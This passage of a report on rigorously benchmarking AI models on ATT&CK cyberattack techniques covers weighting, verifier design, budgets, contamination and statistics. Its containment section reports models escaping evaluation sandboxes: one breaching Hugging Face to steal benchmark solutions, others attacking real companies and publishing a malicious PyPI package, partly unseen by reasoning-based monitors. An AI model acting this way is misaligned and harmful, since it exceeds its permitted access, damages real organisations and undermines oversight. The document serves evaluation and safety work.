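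Sources use similar figures to mean different things. *MITRE ATT&CK Lateral Movement Techniques*, a blog post by the vendor SenseOn, gives the figure as "80% of a typical attack chain". That could refer to stages or steps, and an attack can have many short steps of one kind and a few long ones of another.

Even a reliable figure for attackers' time wouldn't determine how many tasks a benchmark needs. Someone who uses the same stolen password on 50 machines may spend days on lateral movement but demonstrate only one skill. An AI agent may need minutes for work that takes a person a week. Better reasons to test lateral movement include that it helps attackers reach valuable data and that it is associated with high-risk accounts in Anthropic's records.

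### Benchmarks beside recorded misuse

Guru and colleagues found malware development in about two-thirds of the accounts they studied, but Resource Development, the ATT&CK category that includes it, makes up only 0% to 5% of the tasks in the six benchmarks.

The mismatch is smaller than it looks because the two percentages have different denominators. An account can use many techniques, so the shares of accounts add up to far more than 100%, while each benchmark's shares of tasks add up to 100%. If an observation in Anthropic's data is one technique used by one account, malware development makes up 560 of 13,873 observations, or 4%. That is still a larger share than all of Resource Development makes up in five of the six benchmarks.

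For four other tactics, the published shares of observations allow a more direct comparison:

| Tactic | Share of tasks, range over six benchmarks | Share of tasks, simple average | Share of Anthropic's observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral Movement | 0–11% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Privilege Escalation | 0–21% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Exfiltration | 0–9% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Impact | 0–7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The benchmarks contain about eight times too much lateral movement compared with recorded misuse, but far too little compared with the white paper's estimate of how attackers spend their time.

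Benchmark designers could reply that they test malware development under other names. A task to write a keylogger, for example, might be labelled Collection because that is the program's purpose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda labelled their 100 questions similarly. None of the 126 tactic labels is Resource Development, although some questions ask for scripts or for help with faulty attack code. Sorting 3CB's program-signing challenge by its technique ID would likewise raise that benchmark's share of Resource Development tasks from 0% to 7%.

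This explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The six benchmarks mainly give an agent a target to attack, whereas many of the banned users wanted a tool to use later. Malware requests of this kind are much more common in other tests, including the thirteen prompt sets that Young and Moody reviewed. Most of those sets don't use ATT&CK categories, so a search for Resource Development tasks would miss them.

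Relabelling only the benchmarks would also make the comparison with the misuse records unfair. If a keystroke recorder counts as Collection in a benchmark, it should count the same way in the misuse records, where the same request may now appear under both Collection and Credential Access.

### Why there is no single correct weighting

Anyone computing an overall score for ATT&CK has to decide how much each technique counts. Counting every task equally is one such choice, and it gives the most weight to whichever tactic has the most tasks. If someone pooled 3CB's 15 challenges with the 203 main tasks of CyberPersistBench, persistence would make up 94% of the result.

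The weight given to each type of task can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A solves 80% of malware tasks and 20% of lateral-movement tasks, while model B solves 40% and 60%. If malware counts for 90% of the score and lateral movement for 10%, A scores 74% and B scores 42%. If lateral movement counts for 80% and malware for 20%, B scores 56% and A scores 32%.

Several ways of weighting techniques are reasonable, and each favours different parts of the matrix. One is to count how often techniques appear in published threat reports. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) found Ingress Tool Transfer, Data Encrypted for Impact and Obfuscated Files or Information among the most frequent. Another is to estimate where AI helps attackers most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues,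 2025) found the largest gains for Execution, Impact and Initial Access.

| Basis for the weights | What would count most |
|---|---|
| How many of Anthropic's banned accounts used it | Defense Evasion and Develop Capabilities |
| How strongly it marks a high-risk account | Lateral Movement |
| How often threat reports mention it | Stealth, followed by Initial Access |
| How much AI is estimated to help | Execution, Impact and Initial Access |
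| How much it costs attackers without AI | The bottlenecks in each type of attack |

Frequency data from incident reports and from AI companies tend to underrepresent different stages of an attack. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found no Reconnaissance techniques in its top two priority tiers, and attributes this to how little evidence attackers' first moves leave behind. Weights based on incident reports would therefore undervalue preparation. An AI company sees preparation in users' requests but may never learn what happened on a victim's network, so weights based on its records would probably undervalue the later stages.

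The right choice depends on the purpose. A company deciding which requests to block has good reason to start with the most common ones, while a government worried about rare but severe attacks should care more about the steps that hold skilled attackers back.

### From capability scores to risk

Even with better weights, a benchmark would measure only capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that risk has three parts: a way to cause harm, how often attackers will use it, and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies ways to cause harm and gives partial evidence of how often attackers will use them. Whether attackers adopt a capability also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill and gets past defences.

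Their main example is phishing. Language models write convincing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Difficulty writing emails may never have held attackers back. Some scammers may prefer implausible messages, because only the most gullible people answer them.

The evidence on adoption is old, and the misuse records of 2025 and 2026 show attackers using AI for much more than emails, but the distinction between capability and risk still holds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should track them broadly as an early warning. They accept that any risk framework will miss things, but reply that researchers with limited time have to set priorities.

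AI companies have accepted part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to set out the steps of an attack, for instance with ATT&CK, and to update these threat models regularly.

Murray and colleagues tried to put numbers on the whole chain. They built models of nine types of attack, divided each into ATT&CK steps, and estimated the yearly damage from four factors:

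expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of success and brings in 50% more attackers, the expected damage rises to $30 million. A benchmark score mainly helps estimate the chance of success and is little help in estimating how many new attackers will appear.

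In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI available at the time than without AI. The weakest step is converting benchmark scores into the four factors, which relies on judgement. Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts produced estimates in large numbers. The scores came from Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench's tasks target single machines, so they provide little direct evidence about lateral movement. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

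AI companies' safety policies set thresholds at which a model needs stricter safeguards, but these are mostly yes-or-no limits with vague terms such as "meaningful" assistance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network represents uncertain quantities as nodes, with links that specify how the probability of one depends on another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities of those connected to it.

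Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can move through real company networks. It then passes a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time, perhaps through a shortcut. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 66%

If attacks succeed 40% of the time with a capable model and 10% without one, the estimated success rate rises from 19% to 30%. Other nodes could represent the number of attackers, their skill and the strength of defences.

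The method can combine test results with incident data and expert opinion, giving confident experts more weight. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with AI-assisted phishing and expect the first networks to cover only a few narrow questions. The method's usefulness depends on numbers that benchmark designers rarely publish, such as how often incapable models pass a test. In the example, if that rate were 60% instead of 20%, a pass would raise the probability from 30% to only 39%.

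## How to compare models rigorously on ATT&CK tasks

Several of the studies above get part of the design right. 3CB tries many prompts, CritBench checks the state of the device instead of trusting the agent's report, and MHBench gives every model the same harness. But none of them could support the claim that one model can carry out more ATT&CK techniques than another. A comparison that could support it involves nine decisions, most of which the tester should make before the first run. A tester who makes them afterwards may be tempted to choose whatever gives the clearer result.

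### 1. State the object under test

A model's name can refer to the model alone, the model in a harness, or the product with the developer's safeguards around it. Evaluators need to test the model without safeguards if they are worried about stolen weights, and the product if they are worried about what ordinary users could do with it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before they apply any safety measures, after they add safeguards, and as close to release as possible, in case later training has added abilities.

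"Without safeguards" also needs a definition. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models in those tests ran without the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. If a tester compares a helpful-only version of one model with a safety-trained version of another, the safety-trained model may look weaker only because it refuses more.

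Evaluators should record each run as one of five results: success, failure after a real attempt, refusal by the model, a block by an outside filter, or a breakdown of the test equipment. With all five counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

Dropping the refused runs can still leave a comparison of ability unfair, because two models may refuse different tasks and so be scored on sets of different difficulty. Testing versions that don't refuse is better. An outside tester who can't get those versions could compare the models on just the tasks that both attempted, and report how many there were.

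### 2. Fix the version and draw a sample

The tester should name the exact ATT&CK version, such as 19.1 rather than 19, and convert any older labels to it. In its release notes, MITRE calls an entry "revoked" if it has a replacement and "deprecated" if it doesn't. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which links known software flaws to techniques, replaces revoked labels by following the "revoked-by" links in MITRE's machine-readable data until every label belongs to version 19.1.

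Revocations can change a benchmark's coverage without any change to its tasks. In version 19, MITRE turned nine techniques in the industrial matrix into sub-techniques of five broader ones. Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, for example, both became sub-techniques of Insecure Credentials. A benchmark with one task for each of the nine would then have covered five techniques instead of nine.

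Revoked-by links can't divide an old Defense Evasion score between Stealth and Defense Impairment. But if the original tester published results by technique, someone else can sort them into the new tactics. Security teams have the same problem with their detection rules. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of Elastic's security software, explains how to find and remap the affected rules. The software no longer offers the older labels for new rules.

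A technique can also change while its ID stays the same. *ThreatPilot* (2024), a system that extracts techniques from threat reports, found that MITRE had modified 81.5% of techniques after 2022, so it had to recheck an older set of labels. Many modifications are probably small. MITRE's changelogs distinguish major changes, minor changes and patches such as typo fixes, so a tester updating a benchmark can start with the techniques with major changes.

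After fixing the version, the tester needs a rule for choosing techniques. One option is to draw two at random from each of the fifteen tactics and ten more from the whole Enterprise matrix, for 40 in total. This covers every tactic, but techniques in small tactics are more likely to be selected, so an estimate for the whole matrix has to give them less weight. A tester who prefers other weights, such as how often attackers use each technique, should also choose them in advance.

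Some techniques can't be tested in a sandbox, such as those that require deceiving a real person or buying a server. The tester should remove these before the random draw and publish a list of them with reasons. The results then apply only to the remaining techniques, not to all of ATT&CK. Young and Moody recommend pre-registration for prompt sets, where researchers publicly record their inclusion criteria before they start. Testers could do the same for ATT&CK techniques and also record the random seed for the draw.

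The comparison should test each technique with several procedures, covering more than one platform if the technique applies to several. Three procedures per technique would make 120 tasks.

### 3. Write a verifier and try to fool it

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous test. The first is task validity, which means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The 3CB challenge in which GPT-4o found the flag as readable text in a debugger lacked task validity as a test of privilege escalation. The second is outcome validity, which means the scoring software reports a success exactly when the agent has completed the task. A connectivity test that accepts a script which always prints "online" does not meet this condition.

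Before a model sees a task, the tester should run the verifier on solutions whose quality is known. At least two good ones should use different methods, preferably written by different people, so that the verifier doesn't accept only its author's approach. The bad ones could include a program that:

- does nothing
- prints a success message and does nothing else
- attempts the technique but lacks the necessary permission
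- has the right effect on the wrong machine
- finds the flag by a shortcut

If a verifier rejects all five of these, its true rate of false passes could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. But if the verifiers for all 120 tasks together reject all 600 bad solutions, their average rate is probably below 0.5%. That figure covers only the kinds of cheating the testers thought of, so they should also read the logs of a random sample of successful runs.

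Existing tools can supply many of the correct solutions needed to check a verifier. Atomic Red Team covers single attack steps, and *CyberClear* uses Caldera for chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Models may have memorised these public attacks, but that doesn't matter if testers use them only to check the verifier.

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations are also worth copying in part. MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group on a network protected by a commercial security product, and record what the product detects at each step. MITRE uses the same attack for every product, defines the criteria for detection in advance, and publishes the results step by step without ranking the vendors. A test of models could instead keep the defences the same and vary the attacker.

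### 4. Have two experts label the tasks

A verifier shows whether the effect occurred, but often not which technique caused it. As *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* notes, closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations. Assigning the technique therefore takes some judgement, and two experts should do it independently.

Research on threat reports gives an idea of how well experts agree. *CTI2TTP* (2026), another system for extracting techniques from reports, used the most careful labelling procedure. Three annotators qualified by labelling 30 sentences with at least 80% accuracy. They then read a 20-page guide and practised on five reports. Two of them independently labelled each of the 150 reports. The third settled disagreements and had to cite ATT&CK's description of the technique each time. The researchers also planted sentences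 with known answers to catch careless work.

Three other datasets had simpler annotation procedures. Annotators for *CTI-HAL* (2025) labelled reports about APT29, a Russian state-sponsored group. Annotators for *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* rated existing labels. For *AnnoCTR* (2024), one expert labelled the whole dataset, and a second person, trained mostly in a different field, labelled nine of the documents again.

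| Dataset | What the annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *CTI2TTP* | Assigned techniques to sentences | Kappa of 0.76 |
| *CTI-HAL* | Marked passages and assigned techniques | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 |
| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset* | Rated 147 existing labels on a three-point scale | Weighted kappa of 0.67 |
| *AnnoCTR* | Identified the techniques in each document | F1 of 54% |

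Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The four figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. *CTI2TTP* also ignored sub-techniques, which makes agreement easier. Still, even trained people disagree often enough that one person's labels should be checked.

The *CTI2TTP* annotators disagreed mostly when a sentence described two actions, implied a technique without naming it, or made the tactic clear but not the technique. The last two problems result from vague writing and should be rarer with test tasks, because the experts can label a worked solution and see every command. Tasks that need two techniques will remain a problem, but the experts could record one as the main technique and also list the other.

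With more than 200 techniques to choose from, two experts will rarely agree by chance, so a plain percentage of agreement is nearly as informative as kappa. The labels apply only to the worked solution, so if an agent succeeds in another way, someone has to label that run separately. A judge model could help sort the logs if the tester has measured its errors.

### 5. Equalise the budgets

The Frontier Model Forum says developers have no standard for elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare. One company may spend weeks on prompts and tools for its own model, while an outside tester spends an afternoon on a rival model. In a fair comparison, testers spend the same staff hours on elicitation for each model and use the same practice tasks.

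Testers must choose prompts on practice tasks, then measure success on separate test tasks. Suppose a tester instead tries five prompts on the test tasks, ten runs each, and reports only the best result. If all five prompts have a true success rate of 50%, the best one will score 68% on average, purely by luck. A model tested with twenty prompts will benefit more from this than one tested with five.

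Running every model in the same harness makes the comparison simple, but the harness may suit one model better than another, which can change the ranking. The tester should also run each model in the harness its developer recommends and report both results.

Tokens and time are hard to equalise across models. Some models use more tokens than others for the same work, so a low token limit favours those that use fewer. A time limit favours models running on faster hardware. A dollar limit is closest to what an attacker cares about, but the result can change when prices do. The best solution is probably to set all three limits generously, record how much of each budget every run used, and plot the success rate against cost. If model A leads at $5 per attempt and model B at $50, the tester should report both results, because testing at only one budget would miss one of them.

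### 6. Add baselines and active defences

A model's 60% success rate could mean that the tasks were easy. To check, the tester can give a random sample of the tasks to professionals under the same conditions and record how often they succeed and how long they take. As a second baseline, the tester can run existing attack tools with a simple script and no language model.

The tester needs to publish which tasks the model and the tools each solved, because the gap between their scores doesn't show how much the model adds to what an attacker could already achieve. Suppose the model solves 60% of tasks and the tools solve 45%. The model adds 15 percentage points if it solves every task the tools do, and 55 if the two overlap as little as possible.

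A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps a person. The Frontier Model Forum describes these "uplift studies" as comparisons between people with AI and people with existing resources such as search engines, usually with random assignment. They are expensive, but testing the model alone can't replace them when the question is how well novices perform with a chatbot.

Each task should also run twice, once with defences off and once with them on, so that differences in task difficulty can't explain the result, as they could in CyberPersistBench's comparison. The tester should record whether the defences detected the attack as well as whether they stopped it.

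The exact configuration of the defences also matters. Several companies' safety policies refer to hardened or well-protected targets. Meta's mentions a fully patched corporate network with multi-factor authentication. But the Forum finds limited consensus on security best practice. Readers therefore need a published list of products, versions and settings to interpret a result obtained "with defences on".

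### 7. Limit contamination

Using only unpublished tasks protects the test against contamination, but outsiders can't check private tasks. A tester can instead publish some tasks as examples that outsiders can check, keep the rest private, and compare each model's scores on the two sets. If a model does much better on the published tasks, it may have memorised solutions.

The published tasks may also be easier. To check, the tester can include an older model whose training ended before the tasks were published. Suppose a new model scores 80% on the published tasks and 55% on the private ones, while the older model scores 40% and 35%. The difference in difficulty then explains only about 5 points of the new model's 25-point gap.

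Varying each task also helps, provided that the variation goes beyond random usernames and addresses like those in TACTL. A good variant changes which solutions work, for example by removing the program that the usual solution depends on. The tester then has to update the known good solutions and check that the new version isn't much harder.

Answers can also leak during a test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *30th July 2026*, describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to try to get the solutions to the benchmark it was taking. The incident led other companies to check their own tests. Testers should keep flags, reference solutions and scoring code on systems that the agent can't reach.

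### 8. Contain the tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape, but Claude didn't need to. Anthropic says a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected to the internet, although the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access.

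The six runs belonged to three capture-the-flag exercises:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It extracted login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
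- An internal research model couldn't reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The rate of six in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, is not a useful estimate of the risk for a new test. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so the risk depends mainly on whether the environment is faulty, and a faulty one could lead to an incident on the first day.

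In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. It changed its assessment in September and now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a follow-up study, Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

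Testers therefore can't rely on a model to notice that it has left the exercise. In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices that the company now asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

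1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. Confirm that every task has a solution.
4. State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed. Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
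5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

The third practice matters for both safety and measurement, because in two of the three exercises Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the intended target. It also complicates tests with defences turned on, because the tester may not know whether any attack can still succeed. Either an expert should first find an attack that works, or the task should run under the strictest supervision.

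The fourth practice addresses a mistake in the original prompts, which stated that Claude had no internet access. Claude could therefore dismiss real systems as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but some monitors that review a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A simple rule that cuts the connection when traffic goes to an unlisted address avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

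Two simple measures would also help. Fictional companies could have web addresses ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing and can't belong to a real business. The tester could also replace outside services with simulated ones inside the sandbox, so that techniques for command and control or exfiltration don't need a real connection. Internet access is dangerous even when it's intentional. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

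If a run reaches a real system, its result shouldn't count as a success or a failure. The tester should stop the whole evaluation, inform those affected, and repair the environment before repeating the task.

### 9. Decide what to publish

Researchers who publish everything make their work easy to check but may help attackers. Most prompt sets don't try to balance these concerns. Of the thirteen that Young and Moody reviewed, none restricts access, vets the researchers who ask for it, or has a documented policy for taking material down.

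*AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents connected to online business software, has a more careful release plan. It publishes its code and a protective model so that defenders can build and test safeguards on their own machines. For an official result, people submit their system to the maintainers, who review it before running it, partly to look for signs of misuse.

For ATT&CK tasks, three levels of access would be reasonable:

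| Access | Material | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public | ATT&CK version, sampling rule, technique IDs, results for every technique, budgets, verifier error rates | Readers need it to judge the comparison, and it gives attackers little help |
| Vetted researchers | Test environments, verifiers, selected logs | Others need them to repeat the test |
| The test team only | Unused private tasks, new exploits, working attack code from the models | Publication would spoil the tasks or give attackers something new |

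The table's last row has an exception. If a model finds an unknown vulnerability in real software, the tester should report it privately to the developer, who can't fix it otherwise.

Whether to publish a log has to be decided case by case. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, but withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. If a test stayed in its sandbox, there are no victims to protect, but the log may contain a complete working attack.

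### A worked example: 60% against 50%

Suppose models A and B each attempt 40 techniques, with ten runs per technique. A succeeds in 60% of its 400 runs and B in 50%. A common way to test the difference is to treat all the runs as independent:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.035

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 3 to 17 points, so on this calculation A is clearly better.

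But the runs aren't independent. If A can create a scheduled task once, it can probably do so nine more times, and those nine successes are little evidence that it can carry out the other techniques. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a similar case, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

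Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. Here, the tester would calculate A's success rate minus B's for each technique, which gives 40 differences with an average of 10 points. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 35 points. That is a large spread, but each model in 3CB had challenges that it handled far better than the other. The standard error is then:

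standard error = 35 / √40 = 5.5 points

The 95% interval now runs from about −1 to 21 points. A is probably better, but the data are compatible with no difference. A tester using the first calculation would have declared A better on insufficient evidence.

#### Why more techniques help more than more runs

The standard deviation of 35 points has two sources. The true gap between the models varies by technique, and ten runs give only an estimate of each success rate. Extra runs reduce only the second source. With average success rates of 60% and 50%, chance in ten runs can add at most (0.24 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.049 to the variance (the standard deviation squared). The total variance is 0.35² = 0.1225, so at least 0.0735 would remain however many runs the tester added.

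| Design | Runs per model | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 techniques, 10 runs each | 400 | 5.5 points | −1 to 21 |
| 40 techniques, 20 runs each | 800 | About 5 at best | 0 to 20 at best |
| 40 techniques, unlimited runs | – | At least 4.3 | 2 to 18 at best |
| 80 techniques, 5 runs each | 400 | At most 4.6 | 1 to 19 or narrower |
| 80 techniques, 10 runs each | 800 | 3.9 points | 2 to 18 |

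Doubling the number of techniques from 40 to 80 reduces the error more than repeating the original 40 any number of times. With the total fixed at 400 runs, testing 80 techniques five times each gives a smaller error than testing 40 techniques ten times each.

The first few repetitions are still worthwhile. In an example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, but further runs can cut it by at most two thirds in total. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random to steady its scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the overall estimate less precise.

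If each technique has three procedures, the tester should first average their results within each technique. Treating the 120 tasks as independent would repeat the original mistake, though less severely.

The same approach can tell a tester in advance how many techniques to include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed is:

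(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.35² / 0.10² = 96 techniques

Detecting a difference of 5 points would require 384 techniques, more than the 227 in the Enterprise matrix. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of techniques, so fewer are needed when the sample covers a large part of the matrix. Even so, ranking leading models with close scores would require testing most of ATT&CK, and nobody has tested close to that many techniques.

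### Cost, misuse and saturation

The obvious objection to this protocol is its expense. If each of the 120 tasks takes two working days to build, verify and label, the set takes 240 working days, about a year of one engineer's time. By contrast, 400 runs at $10 each cost only $4,000 per model. Testers therefore tend to add runs instead of techniques, although new techniques would improve the comparison more.

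A shared test set would only need to be built once for all the models tested, and coding agents can draft much of the software. Testers who only want an overall comparison can also use one procedure per technique, so that the same 120 tasks cover 120 techniques instead of 40. The differences between models would vary more from technique to technique, because each would depend on a single procedure, but the overall estimate would probably still be more precise. Testers would learn much less about any individual technique.

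A second objection is that the test set could help attackers. This isn't very convincing for the techniques alone, because ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team are already public. *AgentRedBench* similarly argues that its attacks don't go beyond documented incidents. The verifiers are a bigger concern, because someone with a large set of automatically scored attack tasks could train a model to attack by rewarding each success. That is a good reason to restrict the environments and verifiers even if every technique in them is well known. Restricted material can still leak, so the test team should also plan to replace it.

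The third objection is that models will soon solve everything. Models already score near 100% on several tests, including TACTL and, for the newest OpenAI models, Zero Energy. Such tests can no longer rank the leading models, so a year's work on a test may be useful for only a few months.

Drawing a new random sample of techniques with each ATT&CK release, about twice a year, would slow this down. If a quarter of the techniques carried over each time, testers could see whether a change in scores came from the models or from a harder set. But a random sample of ATT&CK will always contain many easy techniques, so resampling alone can't keep the test difficult. Models have more room to improve when defences are on, and those that solve the same tasks may still differ in time, cost and how often defenders detect them.
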